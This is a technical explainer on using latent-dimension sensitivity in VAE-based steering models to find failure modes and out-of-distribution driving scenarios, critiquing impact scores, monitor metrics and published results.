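# Using latent-dimension sensitivity to find failure modes and out-of-distribution driving scenarios

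## Driving models, latent dimensions and unfamiliar situations

Some driving models compress each camera image into a set of numbers called latent dimensions (a few dozen in research models). Latent-dimension sensitivity measures how strongly the model's steering depends on each of them. Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Exploring Latent Pathways* that this measure could help engineers spot failure modes and situations missing from the training data, but they did not test it on such situations.

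Such a tool is useful because a driving model can fail in unfamiliar conditions without any warning in its output. In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) trained Nvidia's DAVE-II steering network on two scenes in the CARLA driving simulator. The network steered accurately on a straight road in weather like that of the training scenes. When the simulator's rain setting was 60%, higher than in either scene, its predictions went wrong and the car hit a side wall. The network outputs only a steering value, which gave no way to distinguish the bad predictions from the good ones.

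### Unfamiliar inputs, errors and failure modes

Three things went wrong together in the rain, though none of them implies another. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one of a kind that was rare or absent in the training data. A large error is a wide gap, on a given frame, between the model's output and some reference, usually what a human driver did. A failure mode is a recurring set of conditions under which the system fails in the same way.

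Snow makes a good counterexample to the idea that unfamiliar means dangerous. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, trained a driving model only on dry rural roads in summer daylight, then ran it in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenes from recorded drives. On snowy winter roads it succeeded in 99.1% of runs. On urban streets in the same dry summer daylight it managed 60.6%. (A run lasts 200 steps at 30 frames per second, under seven seconds, so a success means holding the road briefly and no more.)

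Driving models are more likely to fail in unfamiliar situations, but they also fail in familiar ones and often succeed in unfamiliar ones. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on 100 pairs of routes in CARLA. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one is built from a known scenario and the other adds something new, such as an unfamiliar obstacle. TransFuser++, a model that combines camera images with laser range measurements, succeeded on 78.5% of the familiar routes and 61.1% of the altered ones. Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% relative to the familiar routes.

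Large errors are a poor guide to failure as well. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), points out that a recorded trajectory is one driver's choice on one occasion. A car that passes a parked van a metre wider than the human did scores a large error but endangers nobody. Small errors can also be dangerous, because a slight bias on every frame can carry a car towards the edge of its lane, where the camera sees views that the training data barely covered and the errors compound. An unusual error on one frame of sun glare is not a failure mode unless it recurs. *Fail2Drive* contains failures that do recur, such as models not stopping when trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road. When a wall stood across the road, in most cases printed with a picture of a road, the scores of the four strongest models fell from around 100 to zero.

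Whether an error becomes a failure also depends on the rest of the vehicle. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) argue in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* for judging the competence of the whole robot in OOD conditions instead of studying the learned model in isolation. In the rain case, switching in time to a controller that relies on radar might have made the same bad steering prediction harmless.

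Another difficulty is that nobody can say exactly where OOD begins. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test images of a standard image classifier. Its accuracy was 93.7% on the original images, then fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% as the brightening factor rose from two to four. It is unclear whether the first step should count as OOD, since the classifier still gets four images in five right. They propose asking instead which inputs the model handles correctly, a set they call the model's scope. The scope depends on the particular model, so retraining the network changes it even though the distance between a snowy image and the training images stays the same.

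The usual reason to monitor for OOD inputs still holds as a tendency. Networks generally do well on data like their training data and worse on other data, which is the rationale *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) gives.

### New conditions, new objects, new roads

Fog, night and snow change how a familiar road looks. A moose or an overturned trailer adds an object that the training data lacked. For a model trained only on crossroads, a roundabout changes the road layout, even in ordinary weather. We distinguish these changes because they reduce performance by very different amounts. Mallak and Maalouf found that, averaged over their models, performance fell by about 31% both when going from day to night and when going from rural to urban roads. It fell by about 10% when animals replaced cars and by about 7% in moderate rain.

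The drops in performance are also not additive. Combining urban roads with night reduced performance by 28.6%, slightly less than either change alone, perhaps because street lighting restores some of the visible edges. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. The number of differences from the training data would not predict either result.

An image classifier that knows only cats and dogs will always mislabel a frog, but a driving model can still respond correctly to an unfamiliar animal in the road, because braking is correct whether or not the training data contained that animal. The worst results in *Fail2Drive* came from routes that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting behind a complete blockage or following pedestrians along the carriageway. The four strongest models lost 53.6% of their combined score on these routes. A detector that looks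 for strange objects could miss a blockage made of ordinary trucks.

### How a variational autoencoder describes an image

An autoencoder is a pair of networks trained together. The encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, and the decoder turns the list back into an image. The variational autoencoder (VAE), which goes back to *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (2013), replaces each number with a bell curve. In 2018, Amini, Schwarting and colleagues at MIT applied the VAE to steering in *Variational Autoencoder for End-to-End Control of Autonomous Driving*. Their encoder reduced each image from 39,600 numbers (66 by 200 pixels in three colours) to 25 latent dimensions.

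For each image, the encoder returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent dimension. The standard deviation expresses uncertainty about that one image. The spread of the dimension over the dataset is a different quantity and can be far larger. For example, the means might range from −2 to 2 during a drive while σ stays near 0.1 on every frame.

The model then draws a value from the bell curve:

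z = μ + σε

Here ε is a random number from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and ε = −0.6, then z = 0.7. Keeping the randomness in ε lets the training procedure calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the result. The decoder turns the drawn values, one per latent dimension, into an image. The reconstruction loss measures how far that image is from the original. Amini and colleagues average the absolute pixel differences, while Bairouk and colleagues use squared differences.

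Reconstruction alone would give the encoder no reason to keep its list orderly. It could shrink every σ towards zero and scatter the means far apart, so that each image had a private address and the values in between decoded to nonsense. Moving a latent dimension by hand would then tell an engineer very little. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) term discourages this. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another, here the encoder's bell curve from the standard normal, and for a single latent dimension it has a closed form:

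KL = ½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, then μ² = 1, σ² = 0.25 and ln σ² = −1.386, so KL = ½ (1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) = 0.818. Of that, 0.5 comes from the mean being off centre and 0.318 from the curve being too narrow. With μ = 0 and σ = 0.1, KL rises to 1.81, all of it because the curve is too narrow. KL is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. If a dimension has those values for every image, the decoder receives pure noise there, and the dimension carries no information. Training adds up KL over all the latent dimensions and weighs the total against the reconstruction loss, so a dimension has to improve the reconstructed image enough to offset its KL. A driving model adds a third loss for steering errors.

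### Two sensitivities

When rain begins on an otherwise unchanged road, some latent dimensions will change and others won't. A latent dimension's sensitivity is how much it changes with the scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues measured a version of this on a VAE with 30 latent dimensions by tracking how each dimension's KL term varied between scenes. Dimension 2 varied most when the rain differed, and dimension 25 varied most when the brightness differed. The separation was imperfect, since dimension 25 also varied second most for rain.

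Output sensitivity is how much the driving command changes when one latent dimension changes and the rest stay fixed. An engineer can measure it without images of rain, by taking the encoding of any image, changing one number and running the steering part of the network again. The impact score that Bairouk and colleagues propose is based on this procedure.

The effect of a scene on the driving depends on both how far the scene shifts each latent dimension and how much the steering responds to that shift. If the steering network receives information about the image only through the latent dimensions, then for small changes the effect of rain on the steering is approximately the sum, over all dimensions, of the shift in each dimension times the steering change per unit of that dimension. The following example uses invented numbers.

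| Latent dimension | Shift when rain begins | Steering change per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 | 0.2° | 0.3° |
| B | 0.1 | 8° | 0.8° |
| C | 0 | 12° | 0° |

Dimension A responds most to the rain and C has the highest output sensitivity, but B contributes most of the 1.1° change, so neither ranking alone would have put B first. If B had shifted by −0.1 instead, the contributions would have partly cancelled, leaving a change of −0.5°. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the changes grow, and heavy rain may push a dimension well beyond the range over which its effect was measured. Even an exact figure would not show whether the steering change was a mistake, because some changes in the scene, such as a bend in the road, should change the steering.

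Most work on these sensitivities concerns networks that compute a steering value from one front camera, a design that driving researchers have largely moved on from. The planners that Guan and colleagues survey usually take several cameras, sometimes with laser measurements. Many of them arrange the features they extract in a bird's-eye-view grid, which represents the positions of lanes, vehicles and free space as seen from above. They usually output a trajectory, which a separate controller converts into steering and speed. Some recent systems also predict the consequences of candidate trajectories, or use language models to reason about the scene. These planners still count as end-to-end because their intermediate steps are trained to serve the final driving behaviour. For such a planner, output sensitivity would have to measure how far the planned path moves. A dense grid also holds far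 more numbers than the few dozen that an engineer can alter one at a time.

### Grading an alarm

A monitor is a program that runs beside the driving model and flags inputs or outputs that should not be trusted. Many monitors compute a novelty score, which measures how much an input differs from the training data, and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The score is not a probability of failure. To check the alarms, an engineer needs a failure label, which is the rule that decides afterwards whether a frame counted as a failure, such as a path error above 2 m. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 frames.

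| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| No alarm | 10 | 860 | 870 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of failures that set off the alarm (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of alarms that were right (40 of 130, or 31%). The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless frames that set off the alarm (90 of 950, or 9.5%). Ramakrishna and colleagues describe precision and recall correctly in words but swap the two formulas, so the values they report call for caution.

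Precision depends heavily on how rare failures are. If only 5 frames in 1,000 are failures, a monitor with the same recall and false-alarm rate catches 4 of them and raises about 94 false alarms, so its precision drops to 4%.

AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that the monitor ranks a random failure above a random non-failure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 50 failures and 950 non-failures, which make 47,500 such pairs. If the monitor gave only alarm or no alarm, it would rank 34,400 pairs correctly (40 × 860) and 900 wrongly (10 × 90), and tie on the other 12,200. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.85. A real novelty score also ranks frames within each row, which breaks most of the ties and can raise or lower the AUROC.

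The same calculations also work with columns labelled "OOD" and "familiar", and many published results use those labels. The resulting figures measure how well novelty is detected. Guérin and colleagues compared both kinds of evaluation on 54 combinations of dataset and network and concluded that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety.

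## Training a driving model whose latent dimensions can be tested

To measure output sensitivity, an engineer needs a model that computes its steering from its latent dimensions. Amini et al. and Bairouk et al. (2024) both trained a VAE and a steering output together, but only Bairouk et al.'s design lets every latent dimension affect the steering.

### Steering as one of 25 latent dimensions

In the 2018 model, the image passes through five convolutional layers, which pick out visual patterns, and then through fully connected layers that output a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 25 latent dimensions. Amini and colleagues trained one dimension to match the curvature of the human driver's path, which converts easily into a steering angle. The other 24 have no labels. The decoder receives all 25 values, including the curvature.

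The data came from about four hours of driving around Boston, three for training and one for testing. Amini and colleagues kept only the stretches where the car was holding its lane, so the main camera's footage included few views from a car that had strayed. They got those views from two extra cameras, about 60 cm to either side, and altered the steering labels to point the car back towards the centre. The model receives one image at a time. Amini and colleagues report that networks trained on image sequences did well on recorded data but drifted off the road when they controlled a real car.

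The combined loss has three terms:

L = 0.033 × steering loss + 0.1 × reconstruction loss + 0.001 × KL

The steering loss is the squared difference between predicted and actual curvature, averaged over the images. Amini and colleagues weighted the loss terms so that none would dominate training.

In this design the encoder outputs the steering value directly, and no part of the network computes it from the other 24 dimensions, so their output sensitivity is zero. Changing the dimension that represents snow, for example, changes the decoded image but not the steering. An engineer could decode the altered values and put the resulting image through the encoder again, but any flaws in the decoded image would then affect the steering too. Amini and colleagues used the 24 dimensions for other purposes, such as flagging unfamiliar images and resampling the training data towards rare scenes.

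### Steering computed from 32 latent dimensions

Bairouk and colleagues compress each 78 by 200 pixel colour image to 32 latent dimensions, then pass all 32 to both the decoder and a separate controller that outputs the steering command. The controller is a neural circuit policy, a recurrent network with 19 neurons and only some of the possible connections between them. Each neuron carries a state from one frame to the next, so the steering depends on recent images as well as the current one. The neurons are liquid time-constant cells. A differential equation governs each cell's state, and the input affects how fast the state changes.

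All 32 dimensions feed the controller, so an engineer can measure how sensitive its output is to each one by running the controller with and without a change to that dimension. Both runs have to start from the same controller state. Otherwise, a difference left over from earlier frames would look like an effect of the change.

The loss again has three terms:

L = 0.1 × reconstruction loss + 0.001 × KL + 0.066 × steering loss

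The steering loss weights each frame by exp(λ|y|), where y is the driver's steering command and λ is a chosen constant. Most driving is nearly straight, so without this weighting a model that barely turned could still score well. A frame on a bend where λ|y| is 1 counts about 2.7 times as much as one with the wheel centred.

Bairouk and colleagues use β for the reconstruction weight (0.1), γ for the KL weight (0.001) and α for the steering weight (0.066). This differs from the widely used β-VAE, where β multiplies the KL term and values above 1 push the encoder harder towards the standard normal distribution. A reader who assumes the β-VAE convention would take β = 0.1 to mean that KL has a tenth of the weight of reconstruction, when it has a hundredth.

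### Choosing the weights and the number of dimensions

A builder can't safely copy these weights to another dataset, because Bairouk and colleagues sum the squared pixel errors over the whole image. If each pixel has one value between 0 and 1 and a typical error of 0.05, the squared errors over 15,600 pixels add up to 39, which contributes 3.9 to the loss after weighting. If each of the 32 latent dimensions has a KL of 1.5, together they contribute 0.048. Doubling the image's height and width would quadruple the reconstruction term without changing the KL term. Storing pixels as values from 0 to 255 would multiply the reconstruction term by about 65,000.

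The loss weights imply an assumption about noise. In the standard derivation of the VAE, KL has a weight of 1 and the squared pixel error has a weight of 1/(2s²), where s is the standard deviation of the noise assumed in each pixel. Dividing the 2024 loss by 0.001 gives KL a weight of 1 and reconstruction a weight of 100, so s is about 0.07, or 7% of the brightness range on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the KL weight is equivalent to assuming more noise, which blurs the reconstructions and leaves fewer dimensions in use.

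Amini and colleagues trained models with 400, 100, 50, 25 and 15 latent dimensions and chose 25, which gave the best fit on validation data with realistic reconstructions. Fewer dimensions are also less work to test, though each must then encode more of the scene. Ramakrishna and colleagues later automated the search for both the number of dimensions and the KL weight.

Both teams trained the encoder, decoder and steering output jointly, which helps preserve details that matter for driving but cover few pixels. An encoder trained only to reconstruct images could drop a faint, distant lane marking with almost no increase in reconstruction error, whereas the steering loss penalises the omission if the marking affects steering. However, retraining with a different steering weight can change what every latent dimension represents, making any earlier analysis of the dimensions obsolete.

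A builder can instead train the VAE on images alone, freeze the encoder and then train a controller on the latent dimensions. Only the second stage needs steering labels, and several controllers can share the same encoder. Ramakrishna and colleagues kept their VAE separate from the DAVE-II steering network. The VAE's latent dimensions can show that the scene has changed, but the steering output has no sensitivity to them because DAVE-II doesn't take them as input.

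### Unused dimensions

A VAE with 32 latent dimensions may use far fewer. In posterior collapse, a dimension keeps a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1 for every image, because using it would increase the KL term by more than it would reduce the rest of the loss. With the 2024 weights, a dimension with an average KL of 1.5 adds 0.0015 to the loss. Using it lowers the total loss if it reduces the summed squared pixel errors by more than 0.015, even if it doesn't help the steering. With a KL weight of 0.1, it would have to reduce them by more than 1.5.

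Collapsed dimensions are easy to detect because their KL divergence, averaged over a validation set, is near zero. Bairouk and colleagues mention collapse only as an obstacle to inspecting dimensions by hand, and they do not report how many of their 32 dimensions were in use.

An undetected collapse can corrupt a sensitivity test. Suppose a builder trains the controller separately on the encoder's means. A collapsed dimension is then always close to zero, so training barely changes the controller's connections to it from their random starting values. When an engineer moves that dimension, the steering may change a great deal, although no training image produced such a change. Training the controller on values sampled from the encoder's distribution instead of its means reduces the risk, because noise in the collapsed dimension makes the steering worse until training weakens those connections.

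### Several factors in one dimension

A dimension that is in use may still represent several things at once. Amini and colleagues argued that an encoder with so few dimensions should avoid redundancy and learn distinct features, and they showed six dimensions with recognisable meanings, including lane markings and surrounding vehicles. But avoiding redundancy does not prevent a dimension from mixing features, because it only discourages two dimensions from carrying the same information.

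The difficulty is partly mathematical. Suppose the car's position in the lane, a, and the brightness of the scene, b, are independent standard normal variables. A model could store a in one latent dimension and b in another, or it could store (a + b)/√2 in one and (a − b)/√2 in the other. These mixed values are also independent and standard normal, and a decoder can recover a and b from them exactly, so it can produce the same images. In the mixed version, changing one dimension both moves the car sideways and changes the brightness, so an engineer could not tell which change affected the steering.

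Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved more generally, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, that unsupervised training cannot guarantee disentanglement without inductive biases, which are assumptions built into the model and the data. Disentanglement means that each dimension represents one underlying factor. A VAE does have some inductive biases. For example, its encoder gives each dimension an independent standard deviation, which can favour one set of axes over another. However, the favoured axes need not be the ones an engineer would choose.

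In their experiments, well-disentangled models also seemed impossible to identify without labels, and better disentanglement did not clearly reduce the amount of data needed for later tasks. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) added that different measures of disentanglement do not always agree. A builder who picks the VAE with the best score may therefore be choosing it for a peculiarity of the measure rather than for better disentanglement.

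Labels can help, but only partly. In *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner (2026) studied a VAE with ten latent dimensions, one of them trained to represent the type of manoeuvre, such as another car cutting in from the left. The model was trained on about 44,600 manoeuvres recorded on German highways and generates vehicle movements for testing driver-assistance systems. When Mammen and colleagues varied one dimension at a time, the labelled one mainly changed the other car's starting position across the road. Another dimension controlled both that car's starting and final speeds, which is unsurprising if the two are usually correlated in the recordings. Six of the ten had weak effects or none, but they may not have collapsed, since the test covered only twelve measures of motion and started from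 a single average manoeuvre.

Mammen and colleagues also compared the VAE with principal component analysis (PCA), a much simpler method that finds the directions along which data varies most, and found that the VAE was not always better. They measured how much of the variation in each quantity a single dimension could explain. The best VAE dimension explained 64% of the variation in final position across the road, compared with 52% for the best principal component. PCA did better on the change in speed, explaining 77% compared with the VAE's 50%.

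### The cost in accuracy

Amini and colleagues compared their VAE with a regression network of almost the same design, but with a single steering output and no decoder. The two had nearly identical steering losses on the training data. On the validation data, the VAE's loss was about 4.4, compared with 3.8 for the regression network. They report a 14% increase, though the rounded losses give about 16%, and equate the increase to a mean error of 1.4 degrees at the steering wheel. With only one result for each model, it is unclear how much of the gap would remain after retraining.

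Bairouk and colleagues used tenfold cross-validation, dividing the recordings into ten segments and testing on each one after training on the other nine. Their model had an average test error of 4.67, with a spread of 3.74, compared with 3.22 and a spread of 3.92 for a version that used an ordinary convolutional network instead of the VAE. They describe the difference as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

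The spreads are too large to establish that difference from these averages. If they are standard deviations over ten independent segments, the standard errors of the two averages are 1.18 and 1.24, and the standard error of their difference is 1.71, which is larger than the 1.45 gap. An approximate 95% interval for the true difference runs from −2 to 5, so the VAE could be better.

But this calculation may understate the evidence. Some road segments are probably hard for both models, and the spreads include that shared difficulty. If the VAE's error was between 1 and 2 higher on each of the ten segments, the VAE would clearly be less accurate despite the large spreads. Checking this would require each model's error on each segment, but the published table has only averages and spreads. Also, the convolutional results come from a 2020 paper by Lechner and colleagues, so the two sets of training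 runs may have differed in other ways.

Other entries in the table suggest that using the VAE does increase error. With a standard recurrent controller (an LSTM) of 64 units, the VAE's error was 4.70 and the convolutional network's was 3.17. With 19 units, the errors were 6.75 and 3.38. All three comparisons use the same recordings, so they are weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be. The training errors of the original pair differ more clearly, at 0.73 for the VAE and 0.43 for the convolutional version, with spreads of 0.22 and 0.26. There is also little support for Bairouk and colleagues' claim that their model beats the convolutional ones with randomly or fully connected controllers, because those models' errors (5.19 and 5.18) also have large spreads.

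These figures don't measure how long each model would stay on the road. In the 2024 test, each prediction started from the recorded human drive, so errors could not compound.

### Training a VAE or analysing an existing planner

A team that already has a planner can look for testable directions in its internal features without changing the driving network. PCA is the easiest way to start. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) applied it to VAD, an end-to-end planner. They averaged VAD's front-camera features into 1,024 numbers and its bird's-eye-view features into 256, then reduced each set to 128 principal components. They used these components for monitoring and did not alter them to see how the plan changed. Because the averages do not record where in the image or the grid each feature occurred, an engineer who raises one component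 would have to choose how to spread the change over those locations.

PCA also works well on the planned path. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025) found that 16 components captured over 99.97% of the variance in driving trajectories, and that some of them corresponded to length, speed or curvature. *Conditional Flow Matching for Continuous Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied 12 such components one at a time. The first two largely determined where the vehicle could reach in eight seconds, and the last eight finely adjusted the path's shape. These components describe the car's motion, so they cannot isolate a cause in the scene such as rain.

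Sparse autoencoders, a newer option, re-express a network's internal features as a list with only a few entries active at a time, in the hope that each entry will have one recognisable meaning. In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) inserted one into the planner GTRS, just before the part that scores candidate trajectories. The planner's benchmark score, which combines safety, rule-following and progress, fell from 0.524 to 0.497 with a 256-entry autoencoder in place.

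A version with 128 entries reproduced 98% of the variance in the planner's features, but the driving score fell by a fifth, to 0.418. The missing 2% evidently mattered for driving, so keeping only the largest principal components is also risky. A version with 1,024 entries scored 0.552, higher than the original planner, so small differences in this score should be interpreted with caution.

Motzkus and Bernhard then switched off three entries that seemed to have a harmful influence in the 256-entry version. The score rose from 0.497 to 0.593, mainly because the car stayed within the drivable area more often, though its progress score fell from 0.638 to 0.538. This shows that the entries affect the chosen trajectory, but not that each one represents a single concept. For example, an entry associated with a car ahead also influenced the score for obeying traffic lights, probably because queues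 and traffic lights often appear together.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, found something similar to posterior collapse. Their planner combines a front-camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction into a single list of 384 numbers. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 384 entries, of which at most 24 can be active at once. On 106,360 validation frames, 44 entries were never active, and 81 more were active on fewer than 0.5% of frames.

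Much of what remained had little to do with the scene, as route instruction and recent motion accounted for 67% of the variation in the entries. The image alone accounted for 14.3%, and its interactions with the other inputs for a further 18.5%. To test the link to the scene, Gagvani and colleagues edited images, for example by turning a green light red, and recorded which entries changed. They then raised those entries directly and measured the change in planned braking. The two effects had the expected relationship in 61% of cases, but the correlation was only 0.172. They did not test what happened when the car acted on the altered plans.

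The choice of layer also matters. *Depth-Wise Probing and Pruning of the Planning Token* (2026) took the internal state that a driving model uses for planning and fed its value at each depth to the same frozen planner. The average trajectory error fell from 6.23 m at the start to 2.11 m at the final layer, and in most types of scenario half of the improvement came by the middle of the network. In the scenarios where the navigation command varied enough to test, it could already be read with 95 to 98% accuracy after the first layer. An engineer who analysed an early layer might therefore find a clear representation of the command but little of the eventual plan.

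The method is easier to learn on a small VAE, because the decoder can show how changing a dimension alters the image and there are only a few dozen dimensions to check. But engineers who need to know how a particular planner fails should start with that planner's own features, because a VAE trained to steer from the same images is a different driving model and may fail in different scenes.

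## Scoring how much each latent dimension changes the steering

Bairouk and colleagues score a latent dimension by shifting it and measuring how much the steering command changes. The score depends on the size of the shift as well as on the controller. They shift each dimension by two encoder standard deviations, which can rank a nearly unused dimension above one that the steering relies on throughout a drive.

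### The impact score

The procedure starts by encoding one image, which gives a latent vector z and an encoder standard deviation σ for each dimension. For dimension j, the engineer then runs the controller three times. The first run uses the unchanged vector and gives the steering command y₀. The second raises dimension j by 2σ and gives y₊, and the third lowers it by 2σ and gives y₋. All the other dimensions keep their values. The impact score is the mean of the three absolute differences:

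I = (|y₋ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₋|) / 3

In an invented example, a dimension has a value of 0.4 and an encoder standard deviation of 0.25. The controller runs with the dimension at −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and outputs steering commands of −0.6°, 1.0° and 1.8°. The pairwise differences are 1.6°, 0.8° and 2.4°, so the impact score is 1.6°.

The unchanged run is the same for every dimension, so a model with 32 dimensions needs one encoder run and 65 controller runs per image (one unchanged, plus two for each dimension). Decoding the shifted vectors can also help label what each dimension represents.

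The score has a simpler form. Among any three numbers, the largest difference equals the sum of the other two, so the three differences always add up to twice the range:

I = ⅔ × (highest command − lowest command)

In the example, two thirds of 2.4° is again 1.6°. If the output moves steadily in one direction as the dimension rises, the two shifted runs give the highest and lowest commands, so the score is two thirds of the gap between them. The unchanged run affects the score only when both shifts push the steering the same way. For example, with commands of 1.8°, 1.0° and 1.8°, the two shifted commands are equal, but the score is 0.53°.

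For a controller that is linear over the range of the shift, the score depends on just two quantities. If the steering changes by g degrees per unit of the dimension, each shift changes the command by 2σ|g|, and the two shifted commands differ by 4σ|g|. The mean of the three differences is therefore:

I = (2 + 2 + 4)/3 × σ|g| = (8/3) σ|g|

The factor of 8/3 is the same for every dimension, so the ranking depends on σ|g|, the encoder standard deviation times the steepness of the steering response.

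The score has no sign, so it doesn't show whether raising a dimension steers the car left or right. It also doesn't use the driver's actual command, so it doesn't measure error, even though Bairouk and colleagues call the controller's outputs in this test "steering error predictions".

They also don't specify where the shift starts. Their algorithm takes z, μ and σ from the encoder and shifts z, which in a VAE is normally a random draw around the mean μ. The starting point makes no difference if the controller is linear, but it does if the response is curved, because raising a draw that is already one standard deviation above the mean by two more puts it three above. Starting from the mean makes the score repeatable.

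An engineer who prefers random draws must use the same draw in all three runs, because fresh noise in each run would hide the effect of the shift. Suppose each of the 32 dimensions has σ|g| = 0.1°. A shift of two standard deviations in one dimension changes the steering by 0.2°, but two independent draws of the whole vector typically give commands that differ by about 0.8°.

### How the step size decides the ranking

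The next example uses invented numbers and assumes a linear controller. A dimension's dataset spread is the standard deviation of the encoder's means for that dimension over the whole dataset.

| | Dimension A | Dimension B |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder standard deviation | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Steering change per unit | 4° | 0.3° |
| Dataset spread | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Score with steps of two encoder standard deviations | 0.53° | 0.72° |
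| Score with steps of twice the dataset spread | 10.7° | 0.32° |

Both rows use the same controller. B ranks first with Bairouk and colleagues' steps, but A ranks first by a factor of 33 when the steps are scaled to the dataset.

Dimension B is close to posterior collapse. If the means of both dimensions centre on zero, the average KL is about 3.0 for A and 0.09 for B, so B carries very little information about the image. A nearly collapsed dimension still gets some of the longest steps in the model, because its encoder standard deviation is close to 1. A ranking by impact score should therefore include each dimension's average KL.

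The encoder standard deviation also depends on how strongly the decoder responds to a dimension. In *On Implicit Regularization in β-VAEs*, Kumar and Poole (2020) derived an approximate formula for the best encoder uncertainty in a VAE with no steering output. For a single dimension whose effect on the image does not overlap with the effects of others, and with pixel noise of standard deviation 1, it reduces to:

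σ² = 1 / (1 + r²/β)

Here r is the size of the image change per unit of the dimension (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes), and β is the weight on the KL term. With β = 1, a dimension with r = 3 has σ = 0.32 and one with r = 10 has σ = 0.10. If the steering changes by 2° per unit of either dimension, the impact scores are 1.7° and 0.53°, so the dimension that changes the image less scores about three times as high.

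When r²/β is large, σ is roughly √β/r, so the impact score is proportional to |g|/r. The score then measures how much the steering changes for a given amount of change in the decoded image. This helps an engineer find faint details that strongly influence driving, but it is a poor guide to which dimensions account for most of the steering over a drive.

In joint training, noise in a dimension with a steep steering response increases the steering loss, so training tends to shrink σ there. A large g then comes with a small σ, and their product can hide differences between dimensions that the gradient would show.

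Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays* that a VAE's decoder learns to filter out changes the size of the encoder noise, because it has to reproduce the same image from every draw around the mean. A controller trained on sampled values should likewise learn to ignore such changes, since every draw for an image comes with the same steering label. About 95% of draws fall within two standard deviations of the mean, so the impact score largely measures a response that training discourages. It is therefore more informative about sensitivity to encoder noise than about the effects of real changes in the scene.

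### Larger steps and unrealistic latent vectors

Steps scaled to the dataset spread are closer than fixed steps to the changes in a dimension during driving. Mammen and colleagues used both kinds in their manoeuvre generator. They moved each dimension up to three dataset standard deviations either side of the training mean, and separately applied fixed steps of 0.1 to 0.5.

Across all manoeuvres, the responses were far from linear. Even a fourth-degree curve explained only 34% to 77% of the variation for the five pairs of dimension and physical quantity with clear effects. Simpler curves were enough within a single type of manoeuvre, but their shape varied. The final position across the road responded linearly when another car moved out of the lane to the left, whereas manoeuvres that crossed several lanes needed a cubic curve. Doubling a step may therefore not double the effect, and a response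 measured in one kind of scene may not apply to another.

Large steps can also move the latent vector into a region where the model has never operated. *From Points to Spheres* (2025) raised the first eight latent values of a 128-dimensional autoencoder by amounts from 0.1 to 15. Small increases barely altered the decoded digits, while large ones degraded them, sometimes to pure black. A controller would still output a steering command for such a vector, but the command would not be evidence of how the controller behaves on any real image.

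A latent vector can be unrealistic even when each of its values is ordinary. Suppose a model uses two latent dimensions to store the direction of sunlight as a point on a circle. The points (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1) both lie on the circle. Changing only the first value of (0.7, 0.7) to zero gives (0, 0.7), which lies inside the circle and matches no direction, although both values are common in the data. Limiting each dimension to its observed range would not prevent this.

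Leeb and colleagues offer a check that needs no labels, which is to decode the changed vector into an image and then encode that image again. Suppose an engineer raises dimension 7 from 0.4 to 1.4. If the second encoding puts it at about 1.3 and leaves the other dimensions nearly unchanged, the decoder can express the shift in an image and the encoder can detect it. If dimension 12 also moves from −0.2 to 0.6, the two dimensions are linked, and the engineer should consider shifting them together. If dimension 7 returns to about 0.4, the encoder could not detect the shift in the image, because either the dimension has collapsed or the vector lies outside the region that the decoder handles.

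Leeb and colleagues summarise these responses in a matrix. The entry for dimensions j and k is:

M = √(½ × average squared change in dimension k when j changes)

The starting vectors and the replacement values both come from the standard normal distribution. The diagonal entry for a dimension is then close to 1 if the encoder fully recovers the change and close to 0 if the encoder can't detect it. Because reconstruction is imperfect, even an unchanged vector moves a little when decoded and re-encoded, so the result for the changed vector should be compared with the result for the unchanged one.

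In a jointly trained driving model, a realistic shift can fail the check because the decoded image may not show a change in a small detail that only the steering loss preserves. After a failed check, the engineer should test the effect with real image pairs before relying on the score.

Another option is to replace a dimension's value with its value from another recorded frame. This avoids choosing a step length but can still create unrealistic combinations of values. For a linear controller and bell-shaped data, the average steering change is about 1.13 times the dataset spread times |g|, which gives 4.5° for dimension A and 0.14° for B.

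### Gradients

The gradient is the steering change per unit of a dimension for a vanishingly small step:

G = |∂y/∂z|

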